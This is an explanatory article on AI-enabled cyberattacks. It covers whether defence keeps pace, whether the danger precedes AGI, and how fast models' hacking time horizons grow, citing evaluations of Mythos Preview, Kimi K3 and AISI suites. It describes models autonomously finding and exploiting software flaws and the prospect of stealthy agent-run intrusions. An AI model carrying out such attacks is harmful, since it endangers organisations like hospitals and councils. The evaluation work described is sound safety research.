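# AI-enabled cyberattack: whether defence can keep pace, and whether the danger comes before AGI

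## Software flaws, attacks and the question of timing

An AI-enabled cyberattack is an attack on computer systems in which artificial intelligence does work that would otherwise need a skilled person, such as finding a weakness in a program, working out how to exploit it, or steering an intrusion. Criminals and governments have attacked computers for decades, but for most of that time a shortage of skilled people limited the harm they could do. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, are loosening that limit. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged in February's *International AI Safety Report* that AI could not yet carry out an attack from start to finish on its own. Models now break into test networks without human help, so that judgement is out of date.

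Defenders have access to much the same technology as attackers, so people disagree about whether defence can keep pace and whether serious danger will arrive before artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work. Both answers depend on what happens to ordinary software flaws.

### The life of one flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that someone can use to break the software's security. For example, suppose clinics, law firms and town councils send each other large files using a fictional program called Ferry. In 2023, one of Ferry's programmers, rushing to finish a feature, leaves out a check on who may open a stored file. Ferry still works normally, so nobody notices the vulnerability.

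Three years later, a security researcher finds the missing check. The flaw is a zero-day until Ferry's maker fixes it, even if the maker already knows about it. The researcher reports it privately, but a criminal group could have found it months earlier, kept quiet, and built an exploit, which is a working way to use a vulnerability to do something the owner did not permit. In this case, the exploit would let the group read other people's files. Many vulnerabilities never get an exploit, because building one takes skill and time.

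The maker spends three weeks writing and testing a patch, an update that removes the vulnerability, and then publishes it. The flaw also gets an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. According to the CVE Program's *About CVE*, the catalogue has one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability, so that professionals can be sure they are discussing the same one. Once the patch and the entry are public, defenders can learn what to fix, but attackers who had never heard of Ferry can also learn where to look.

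Then the users have to install the patch. Customers whose copy of Ferry runs on the maker's own servers have it the same evening. A hospital group tests it for two weeks first, because a faulty update can itself cause disruption. In 2024, one from the security firm CrowdStrike grounded airlines (Lohn, 2025, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*). A town council with one part-time technician takes four months. A law firm has forgotten that it runs a second copy and never patches it. The time between a fix being public and a given user installing it is the patch gap, so each user has its own. In week seven, someone uses the flaw to break into the council's systems. The US government then warns other users, including other councils, by adding the flaw to its catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV), the list of flaws that attackers have used in real attacks.

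Counts of CVE entries are the most visible statistic in this field, but they are easy to misread. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) puts the monthly average for 2025 at about 4,000 new entries and the total for November 2026 at 17,223. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), from the Asia-Pacific internet registry APNIC, reported a mid-year forecast of roughly 66,000 for 2026. Epoch AI's figures put the year's total above 100,000 by the end of November. Trivial bugs do not explain the rise, since 46% of November's entries were rated high or critical in severity, up from 41% a year earlier. But entries are counted by publication date, and some of the growth reflects reporting habits. Linux, for instance, began assigning entries to thousands of old bug fixes in 2024. An entry also often means that defenders now know about a flaw that was previously a zero-day. Whether 17,000 entries in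 a month is good or bad for security depends on how quickly people like the council's technician can act on them.

### From entry to goal

Breaking into the council's Ferry server gives the intruder one machine, but the tax records, or the systems worth holding to ransom, are probably on others. After getting in, an intruder therefore tends to spread to other machines and gain wider permissions before pursuing the goal, which might be copying data, locking it up for ransom or shutting down a service. Bengio and colleagues describe a more detailed "cyberattack chain" that starts earlier, with reconnaissance and the choice of a target. An intruder can also get in without a software flaw, by using a stolen password or deceiving an employee, and patching does not prevent this.

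Each stage of an attack gives the defender a chance to notice it, but some attacks have hardly more than one stage. Lohn gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw that exposed users' private information directly from the servers they logged in to. An attack on Ferry would also have hardly more than one stage if the attacker only wanted the files stored in it.

Who is attacking and who is defending also matters. Attackers range from state agencies with large teams to thrill-seekers who run tools that other people wrote. A big bank has staff watching its network around the clock, while a council may have only one technician. A capability that adds little to what a state agency can already do may greatly increase what a small criminal group can do to a council.

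### The offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance compares how hard it is to attack successfully with how hard it is to prevent or limit attacks. Robert Jervis, a scholar of international relations, introduced the idea in 1978 to assess how likely rivals are to fight. As a rule of thumb, defenders have the advantage in land war because an invader needs about three times their force. In computing, people commonly believe that attackers have the advantage.

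Lohn doubts that there is a single balance between offence and defence to measure. Defenders outspend attackers, which some people take as a sign that offence is winning, but cyberattacks have so far had fairly muted military effects, which suggests the opposite. It is more useful to ask whether a new technology shifts the current balance towards attackers or defenders.

The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) gives the standard argument that attackers have the advantage. An attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, while defenders must secure every asset and entry point. Attackers also choose the victim, the moment and the goal. Defenders have to keep services running and get approval for disruptive changes. They also rely on shared components, so a flaw in one library can expose thousands of organisations at once.

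Defenders have structural advantages too. They decide what connects to what on their networks. They can keep backups, log activity and run heavy analysis on their own machines without hiding it, and share what they learn. They can also slow activity down, for example by holding a very large file transfer until a person approves it. An intruder must get past these defences, usually without knowing in advance what they are, and is nearly always breaking the law, except in state espionage.

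Attackers may need only "one way in" while defenders have "many chances to be caught" on their side, because the first phrase concerns many attempts and the second concerns a single one. Suppose an intrusion takes six steps and the defender has a 20% chance of stopping it at each. A single attempt then succeeds 0.8⁶ of the time, or about 26%, and ten independent attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. If the defender's chance rises to 50% a step, a single attempt succeeds less than 2% of the time and the chance of at least one success in ten attempts falls to about 15%. With a hundred attempts, it climbs back to 79%. These inputs are invented, but they illustrate the pattern Lohn describes, in which defenders must cut the success rate of each attempt to keep the overall risk from rising if automation multiplies attempts. Treating the attempts as independent overstates the attacker's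 chances, though, since a failed attempt can reveal tools and infrastructure and make the next one harder.

A defender with the better AI model can still be vulnerable, depending on how far the flaws it finds overlap with those the attacker finds. Lohn imagines a strong defending AI that finds and fixes a million flaws, and a weak attacking AI that finds a thousand. If both draw at random from a large pool, the attacker needs only one of its thousand to lie outside the defender's million. If the defender finds everything the attacker finds, the attacker has no flaws left to exploit.

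Experts disagree about whether AI will favour attackers or defenders. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that it may favour attackers, while *Deception and Detection*, an article in the journal *International Security*, argues that defence has more to gain.

### What counts as AGI

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed the public to the AGI era. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man defined AGI or offered a test for it, and that no generally accepted test exists.

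Part of the confusion about AGI comes from treating generality and level of skill as one scale. Musser separates them in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, cares mainly about generality and holds that AGI arrived years ago with language models.

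Most other definitions also require skill, but they differ in how much. OpenAI's 2018 charter sets an economic standard, as reported in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026). *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) measures models against a well-educated adult, scoring them from 0 to 100% with tests adapted from human psychology. An expert panel surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* used a stricter standard, which is described in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026). *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses an even stricter one.

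The choice partly decides whether hacking skill can come "before AGI" at all:

| Source | What AGI must do | Where expert hacking falls |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas, in Musser | Handle open-ended tasks through language, at any level of skill | After AGI, which is already here |
| OpenAI's charter, in 吴 | Work autonomously and outperform people at most economically valuable work | Before or after: hacking may lie outside "most" |
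| *A Definition of AGI* | Equal a well-educated adult in breadth and depth of thinking | Before or after: few educated adults can hack |
| Expert panel, in Lee | Beat top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost | Before or after: hacking may be in the other 10% |
| *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* | Equal top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Almost certainly no later than AGI, by definition |

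Under the last definition, it is almost true by definition that dangerous hacking skill will not come after AGI, so the only question worth asking is how long the gap will be. Under the first, the question no longer applies. It remains a real question under the middle definition, which requires AI to match skilled people across most intellectual work. GPT-6 Astra does not clearly meet that definition. 吴 reports that it scores 97.6% on a test of very hard mathematics, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to real office work, and 59.3% on a test of complex professional tasks.

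Forecasts also differ partly because they define their milestones differently. The panel's median date for AGI, according to Lee, is 2050. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a narrower milestone in 2027, a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team working without AI. The 2050 figure still deserves somewhat less weight because the panel, which answered in April and May 2026, includes superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over the previous 18 months superforecasters had underestimated AI progress more than AI experts had.

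### Four rates

The question of timing comes down to four rates:

- How fast frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time, get better at attacking. A common measure is the time horizon: the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate.
- How fast that capability spreads to attackers, whether through weaker safeguards, theft, or open-weight models that anyone can download and run.
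- How fast defenders find flaws, fix them and get the fixes installed.
- How soon AGI arrives.

Suppose the most advanced AI model gains a dangerous skill. Attackers get the same skill L months later and defenders H months later, and defenders then need D months to find and patch the flaws it exposes. The period of exposure is H + D − L months, and if the result is zero or negative, there is no exposure. For example, if defenders get the model at once and attackers get an equivalent after eight months, an organisation that needs six months to repair its systems finishes two months early, while one that needs twenty months is exposed for a year. If the exposure begins before AGI arrives, the danger has come first. This calculation is crude, because new code brings new flaws, so the repairs never quite end, and a state that steals the model early brings L close to zero. But it does show that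 the same advance can be harmless to a bank that repairs its systems quickly and serious for a council that takes longer.

Whether the danger comes before AGI matters because it affects the resources defenders will have. The National Academies expect AI to favour attackers in the near term and perhaps defenders in the long run, because finding flaws and building exploits can easily be sped up, while checking alerts, coordinating teams and deploying patches safely cannot. Those slower jobs require judgement about a whole organisation, such as which hospital ward can lose its computers for an hour and who has to agree to it. General ability would plausibly help most with this sort of work. If the danger comes before AGI, defenders will still have AI that finds bugs and drafts patches, but the rest will depend on today's staff, budgets and approval procedures. If AGI comes first, or at about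 the same time, defenders could have abundant expert labour, but so could attackers, so defence might still not keep pace.

Institutions have been slow to catch up before. The National Academies recount that when computers went online in large numbers around 2000, secure programming practices, reporting rules and cyber insurance developed gradually, after major incidents had shown the need for them. Among the measures they discuss now, controlling access to the strongest models slows their spread to attackers, which they think can give defenders time but will not last. They expect long-term security to come from better software and faster response, which shorten the time needed for repairs.

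## Why hacking skill can become dangerous before AGI

An AI can be dangerous at one kind of work while it is still poor at most others. The argument that hacking could be that kind of work has four premises:

1. Hacking takes place almost entirely inside computers, where AI can already act.
2. A computer can often check whether an attempt worked, so developers can train AI to hack by trial and error.
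3. Attackers can afford to fail most of the time.
4. Modest skill, repeated at scale, is enough to do harm.

If all four hold, AI could make attacks much more dangerous well before AGI arrives.

### The four premises

To attack a computer, a model needs only a connection and the ability to read and write text and run programs, not hands or a laboratory. Cho (2026), in *What is the AGI in Offensive Security?*, argues that every hacking task reduces to manipulating symbols if the target is digital and computable, so a strong enough language model could be fully general within hacking. The argument doesn't establish how strong the model must be, since proving theorems is also symbol manipulation and some theorems took centuries to prove. It also leaves out human targets, and Joshua Saxe, who led AI security work at Meta, told ChinaTalk that deceiving someone is the most common way into a network.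 But a deceptive email is text too, so the premise that hacking is symbol manipulation mostly holds.

The second premise depends on how developers train models for long tasks. As Saxe describes it, they set thousands of copies of a model to work on the same tasks, see which copies succeed, and adjust the model to act more like them. This requires a quick and reliable way to recognise success, which hacking often has, such as whether a protected file opens. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) relied on an automatic tool that separates real errors in a program's handling of memory from imaginary ones. When they sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 such bugs found by an earlier Anthropic model, all were real. They chose this class of flaw partly because it is easy to check, so other classes may suit training less well.

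Lohn describes a tight feedback loop between training AI and using it in this field. Ordinary operations and deliberate experiments both produce training data, and an AI can also fight simulated battles against itself, much as programs taught themselves chess and Go. Because people don't have to supply the examples, the AI's skill isn't limited by theirs, and no human is expert in every branch of the subject. By contrast, a model learning to run a town council's IT department might wait a year for feedback on whether a reorganisation had worked.

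Lohn also cautions that it is unclear how useful simulated data will be, and that there is always least data about the newest tactics. Lohn adds that no attacker, however intelligent, can guess a long random password faster than the available computers allow, or directly break software proved secure, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

The third premise follows from arithmetic. If an attempt costs c and a success brings in V, attacking pays whenever the chance of success is above c/V. If each attempt cost $2 and each victim yielded $2,000, to use invented figures, one success in a thousand would cover the cost. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) conclude in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that AI agents can be effective attackers without being expert hackers. Most definitions of AGI require much more than this. For example, a model that got only one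 tax return in a thousand right would not match a skilled accountant, however cheap it was.

Failed attempts likewise matter little when searching for flaws. Carlini and colleagues ran Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for under $20,000. One run, which cost less than $50, found a 27-year-old flaw. Nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. But these runs took place on isolated machines, where no defender could notice the failures. On a live network, failed attempts can expose the attacker, so Zhuo and colleagues go too far when they treat failure as hardly any constraint on an attacker with AI.

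The fourth premise rests partly on the cost of building an exploit, which is about the same whether three hundred organisations use a program or three million. As Zhuo and colleagues point out, attackers have therefore concentrated on popular software. If Ferry, the fictional file-transfer program, had only three hundred customers, an expert who could spend a month attacking it would do better elsewhere. If AI cut the cost to a few hundred dollars, Ferry would become worth attacking, which would expose customers such as a council with one part-time technician. The attack need not be sophisticated either. Lohn notes that simple attacks have often worked, and that on an easy enough task the best model has no advantage over a worse one.

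### When ability no longer needs skill

In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (July 2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguished between what people understand and what they can do. For most of history the two went together. In 1998 seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. This was partly bravado, but whatever abilities they had came from understanding the systems. "Script kiddies" ran tools that other people had written, without understanding the systems. As those tools spread, the number of potential attackers grew, and Schneier expects AI to increase it dramatically.

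Schneier is also worried about who the new attackers will be. Any doctor knows how to poison someone, but few doctors commit murder. Schneier credits their long training, which teaches a moral code as well as medicine. A commenter on his blog suggested instead that years of study deter impulsive people and give teachers time to fail the dangerous ones. Under either explanation, the years of training provide the protection, and someone who gets hacking ability from AI skips them.

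Another commenter objected that the number of script kiddies makes no difference, because a defence that stops one stops them all. That is fair if they all run the same fixed tool, but less convincing if each has an agent that changes its approach when it meets a defence, as Zhuo and colleagues expect.

According to Carlini and colleagues, engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and woke up to a complete, working exploit. This is good evidence that an attacker can do without security expertise. It is weaker evidence about what a teenager could do with a downloaded model, because these were engineers at the company that made Mythos Preview. Schneier, though, believes that small, freely available models, especially when used in groups, are already as good as the frontier ones.

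The best test so far contradicts him on the hardest work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, CAISI, asked models to write exploits for 41 known flaws in Chrome. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the strongest models reached the most severe outcome, control of the target, on an average of 20 flaws. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that anyone can now download, reached it on none.

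Schneier's distinction strengthens the argument about timing, though he does not spell this out. A person can pick the victim, decide how much to demand and collect the money, while a model supplies the technical skill that used to be scarce. Together they can carry out an attack that neither could manage alone, so the model does not need to be general.

### Whether hacking only follows general ability

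Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to find and exploit flaws. Carlini and colleagues attribute these abilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model better at patching. Claude Opus 4.6 had turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. If hacking skill is a by-product of general ability, perhaps it will advance only as general ability does, and not ahead of AGI.

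Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is more evidence that hacking skill is a by-product. The company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the released model still solved 81% of tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%, and the older K3 solved 33.3%, so the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3. But K3.1 Pro builds on K3 and may have retained whatever K3 had already learned about attacks.

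Other models show that hacking and general ability can come apart:

- Claude Opus 5, which had no training specifically for cyber tasks, matches or beats Anthropic's strongest model of the time, Mythos 5, on some general tests, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Quartz (2026) gives the hacking scores: the two were almost level at finding flaws, at 79.4% and 80%, but Opus 5 completed 4 exploits to Mythos 5's 13.
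- Claude Opus 4.7 was ahead of Opus 4.6 in general ability but similar in hacking, as thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, summarised the results. Anthropic had experimented with holding down its hacking ability during training, ITPro reported.
- Kimi K3 was close to the best American models on general tests, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, while trailing them badly at exploits. Clark also found it somewhat brittle, so its general scores may flatter it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation, meaning training on a stronger model's outputs, as a possible reason for the gap.

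Finding flaws seems to follow general coding ability closely, while exploiting them seems to depend more on the particular model and its training. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of training, because the models may differ in other ways. In all three cases, hacking skill also lagged behind general ability, which doesn't support the idea that a specialist hacking model will get far ahead of other models.

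Even if hacking skill is only a by-product of general ability, it can become dangerous before AGI, because the danger can begin at a lower level of general ability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that dangerous hacking begins at 60 on a scale of general ability and AGI at 90. If general ability rises ten points a year, the danger comes three years before AGI. At thirty points a year, it comes only one year before. The objection does raise doubt about the length of this gap, because faster AI progress gives defenders less time between the two, even if hacking still becomes dangerous at the same level of ability.

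### The parts of hacking that stay general

The most ambitious operations need much more than exploits. Attackers have to learn how the target organisation works, plan over months, deceive people and stay hidden. Saxe's example is Stuxnet, the US-Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear programme. As he remembers it, the attackers set up real centrifuges in a desert to test their weapon. These abilities look much closer to AGI than bug-finding does, and are also harder to train, because there is no automatic way to check whether a particular company's staff would have noticed the model.

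The test results partly fit this. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, performed like a frontier model from February 2026 on narrow hacking tasks, but like one from November 2025 on long attacks that needed sustained planning. A three-month difference in one model is weak evidence. Saxe said in the ChinaTalk interview that models could now carry out every stage of an attack but could not yet do it stealthily, and that this might change within a year. The simulated network that UK AISI and CAISI used to test Kimi K3 had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so success there does not show that a model can avoid detection.

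This objection is right about the hardest operations. Elite state teams already have people who can plan and deceive, and Saxe doubts that a shortage of labour holds them back much. He expects AI to do more for second- and third-tier state programmes, and possibly for armed groups that have no hackers. The fourth premise still applies to criminals, who do not need anything like Stuxnet to extort a ransom from a council. The human partner can also supply some of the planning, but cannot plan thousands of attacks at once. Before AGI, the danger therefore probably lies in many fairly simple attacks, along with a few sophisticated ones that people still direct closely.

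### Definitions that decide the order in advance

Whether dangerous hacking skill comes before AGI depends partly on how AGI is defined, and a vague enough definition can make any order true. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, calls it plausible that in the coming years AI will reach capabilities "widely acknowledged" as AGI. If acknowledgement is the standard, the date of AGI depends partly on public opinion. A spectacular cyberattack could then persuade people that AGI had arrived, in which case the danger and AGI would coincide by definition.

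*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a more useful picture of AGI as the overlap of autonomy, generality and intelligence within a domain. A hacking agent can have plenty of autonomy and domain intelligence but little generality. It would be dangerous without being AGI, which is the possibility the four premises describe.

One can also ask about the order without using the term "AGI". Will AI give attackers expert hacking skill before it can take over the slow parts of defence, such as deploying patches safely? This question bears directly on whether defence can keep pace, and people who disagree about AGI can agree on what would answer it.

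### Capability, widespread harm and catastrophe

People who say that the cyber danger will come before AGI may mean that AI will have dangerous capability, that it will cause widespread harm, or that it will cause a catastrophe. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

Dangerous capability is the easiest to establish, because researchers can test for it without waiting for victims. The evidence would be a model that does hacking work that used to require an expert, but still falls short of skilled people in much other work. Mythos Preview nearly provides that evidence for finding and exploiting flaws. Tests of whole operations would need to include defenders who watch the network and respond. It would also help to compare how ordinary people do on the same tasks with and without the model, since what matters is how much ability it adds.

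Showing that AI has caused widespread harm requires evidence that losses have risen across many organisations and that AI caused the rise. Saxe cites two estimates of the annual damage from cybercrime, $500 billion and $1 trillion, and puts its growth at roughly 10% a year. At that rate losses double in about seven years, even if AI contributes nothing further. If AI added another $50 billion, the increase would be only a tenth of the gap between the two estimates, too small to detect from them. Figures gathered in the same way every year, such as one insurer's claims, would be more informative than a global total, especially if investigators also recorded what the attackers had used AI for.

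According to Saxe, the extra damage from AI looks small so far. He warns against taking much comfort from this, because criminal gangs are businesses and may adopt AI no faster than a consulting firm does. Dangerous capability could therefore exist for some time before it causes widespread harm, and if AGI is close, it could arrive in between. Saxe suggests that policymakers plan for three roughly equal possibilities: nothing changes, things get somewhat worse, or attackers scale up dramatically.

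Showing that AI-enabled hacking could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass deaths or the prolonged loss of essential services across a country, requires a further kind of evidence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that AI could in theory run a cyberattack without humans, but that people do not usually class cyber risks as catastrophic, and that the harm depends on the target. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) assessed hacking within a wider category of dangerous capabilities that also includes weapons development and persuasion. One view recorded there is that such capabilities carry a low probability of very large harm, but this judgement covers the whole category, so it does not establish whether the same is true of hacking alone.

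There is some reason for doubt, because people have predicted a "cyber Pearl Harbor" since the early 2000s and it has not come. Saxe gives the example of a Russian attack that cut power to a couple of hundred thousand Ukrainians for about four hours, until the grid's operators switched to manual control. He also asks what would have happened if Russia had done this in a hundred places at once during an invasion, which a single attacker with many AI agents might one day manage. Evidence that a catastrophe was possible would have to cover not only access to a hundred control systems but also whether the damage would be physical, whether failures would spread from one service to another, and whether enough people still know how to run the equipment by hand. Exercises on realistic copies of power and water systems could test much of this in advance.

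A catastrophe could also happen without widespread harm beforehand. A state at war could cause one with a single well-prepared attack while ordinary cybercrime stayed on its current trend, so low losses among businesses would be poor evidence that power grids were safe.

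## How fast AI hacking capability is growing

The time defenders have to prepare depends partly on how fast AI is getting better at hacking. The usual measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete. From late 2024 to early 2026, the best models' time horizon for hacking doubled roughly every five months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which both appeared in April 2026, beat that trend. Most of the tests are now too easy for the newest models.

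### How a time horizon works

METR, a research non-profit, used the method to measure progress in software engineering, and security researchers have since applied it to hacking. It goes as follows:

1. Collect tasks of very different lengths, from a few seconds of expert work to a full day or more.
2. Time human experts on them.
3. Run a model on the same tasks and record how often it succeeds.
4. Plot its success rate against the human time and fit a smooth curve, which normally falls as the tasks get longer.
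5. Read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter standard.

Suppose a model solves 80% of the tasks that take an expert half an hour, 50% of those that take two hours and 20% of those that take eight. Its 50% horizon is two hours and its 80% horizon is half an hour. These numbers fit a commonly used curve, p = 1 / (1 + (T/H₅₀)ᵇ), where p is the chance of success, T is the task length, H₅₀ is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness, which is 1 here. With b = 2, the model's success rate would fall more sharply around two hours, and its 80% horizon would be one hour.

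A two-hour horizon refers to the time an expert would need, and the model may need only minutes. The horizon applies only to tasks like those in the test, so the model can't necessarily do everything an expert can do in two hours.

Attackers can fail many times and try again, so success rates far below 50% matter too. If the invented curve kept its shape, the same model would succeed 1% of the time on tasks that take an expert 198 hours, or about five working weeks. But the curve is not reliable so far beyond the tasks it was based on, because a model that fails at a long task may fail in the same way on every attempt.

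To measure progress over time, researchers take the best model at each date and fit an exponential curve through their horizons:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

H₀ is the horizon at the start, t the number of months since then and D the doubling time. (H and D are unrelated to the delays they stood for in the earlier formula for the period of exposure.) For example, the horizon of the best models grew from about 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to research reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. That is a 384-fold increase, or 8.6 doublings in seven years, which averages one doubling every 9.8 months.

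### What the doubling times are

AISI tests models on what it calls a narrow suite of cyber tasks, in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that AISI measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. Experts were timed doing over a third of the tasks, and experts estimated the times for the rest. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, based on progress since late 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived.

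Lyptus Research, an Australian AI safety group, did a similar study with 291 tasks, using ten professional hackers to calibrate how long the tasks take humans. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes its finding that the 50% horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months among models released since 2024. The two newest models in the study, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, were above both trend lines.

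| Estimate | Period | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, hacking | Up to November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, hacking | Late 2024 to February 2026 | 80% | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus, in Clark, hacking | 2019 to early 2026 | 50% | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus, in Clark, hacking | 2024 to early 2026 | 50% | 5.7 months |
| METR's data, analysed by AISI, software engineering | From late 2024, without Mythos Preview | 80% | 4.2 months |

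Lyptus got two quite different rates from the same data by starting in different years, so progress seems to have sped up. The recent rates are the better guide to the near future, since few people would now forecast from a trend that starts with GPT-2. AISI and Lyptus also agree on about five months, which adds some confidence in that estimate, though both rely on a small number of leading models.

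Time horizons from different studies can't be joined into one trend, so a higher estimate isn't always a sign of acceleration. In mid-2025, Sean Peters, whose work led to the founding of Lyptus, had already found a doubling time of about five months across models from the previous five years. *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) put the best models' 50% horizon at only six minutes. Changes in method probably account for most of the jump from there to Lyptus's 3.2 hours for February 2026, which would otherwise mean that the horizon had doubled five times in about eight months, or once every seven weeks. *extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) listed several weaknesses of the first version, including that it gave models only one attempt at each task.

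The last row of the table shows that the horizon for software engineering, a broader skill than hacking, has grown at least as fast as the one for hacking. So the speed of progress in hacking is not evidence that hacking is pulling ahead of general ability, which matters for whether danger comes before AGI.

### How far Mythos Preview overshot

Changing the doubling time by a few months changes a forecast considerably. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. After a year, the horizon would be about 45 minutes if it doubled every 8 months, or about 94 minutes if it doubled every 4.7 months. Over the twenty months that the slow organisation in an earlier example needed to repair its systems, the horizon would grow nearly sixfold at the slower rate and nineteenfold at the faster one.

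Mythos Preview came out a little over six months after Sonnet 4.5. For that date, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of just under half an hour at the slower rate and about 40 minutes at the faster. AISI doesn't give a figure for Mythos Preview's horizon, but reports that on every attempt it solved the suite's six longest tasks, each estimated to take an expert over eight hours. If that means its 80% horizon was at least eight hours, it was about 12 times the faster forecast and 17 times the slower one. Going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours takes nearly five doublings, which should have taken about 23 months at the faster rate and 39 at the slower.

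GPT-5.5 did almost as well. It solved five of the six tasks every time, and it solved the sixth every time after AISI lifted the limit on how much text it could read and write.

These multiples are rough, because AISI used Sonnet 4.5 only to illustrate what a horizon means. If AISI's trend line passed above Sonnet 4.5's horizon, the two models exceeded the trend by less than these multiples. AISI says only that both models substantially exceeded the trend, and that it is unclear whether they are a one-off or the start of a faster trend. One extraordinary model hardly changes a trend fitted to many. For example, adding Mythos Preview to METR's software data shortens the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4.0.

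A different method gives a smaller overshoot. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking tests into a single index. Such an index estimates test difficulty and model ability together, so it can compare models that didn't all take the same tests. Epoch AI then drew a straight line through the scores since early 2025 and measured how far each new model was from it. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the line, meaning a model that good would have appeared about 7 months later on the old trend. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

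The 90% intervals are wide, at 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5. But both are entirely above zero, so each model was very likely ahead of the trend. It is less certain that Mythos Preview was far ahead of GPT-5.5, because the intervals overlap. Epoch AI thinks it was, and that some people missed this because they compared GPT-5.5 with an early internal version of Mythos Preview or used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

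Seven months is probably a better estimate of the overshoot than the roughly 17 months implied by the calculation from Sonnet 4.5, because it rests on more tests and doesn't depend on one model as a starting point. But Epoch AI's index mostly measures how well models build exploits, so it is weaker evidence about other parts of an attack. The index also includes results from AISI and some of the same public tests that Lyptus used, so it isn't independent confirmation.

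### Few long tasks, and uncertain human times

Six tasks is a very small sample. A model that reliably solved 80% of tasks of over eight hours and always failed the rest would still have a 26% chance (0.8⁶) of a perfect score on six. AISI would need fourteen such tasks to bring that chance below 5%. The six results are much better evidence that the 50% horizon is over eight hours, since a model that could solve only half of such tasks would get a perfect score less than 2% of the time. AISI acknowledges that a larger sample might include long tasks that models find easier or harder.

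The human times for those six tasks are also the least reliable, because AISI timed few experts on them. If every human time were double the true figure, every horizon would be doubled too, and the doubling time wouldn't change. But it would change if only the times for the long tasks were wrong. Suppose the horizon seemed to grow from 15 minutes to eight hours in two years, which is five doublings, or one every 4.8 months. If the eight-hour tasks really took experts four hours, the horizon doubled only four times, or once every six months.

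*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's software data and gives an idea of how large such errors might be. It found that doubling times changed by less than 10% however the analysis treated uncertainty in the human times. The horizons themselves were more sensitive. They would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the timings were off by as much as one person typically differs from another. Counting failed human attempts, which METR had left out, raised them by 28–47%.

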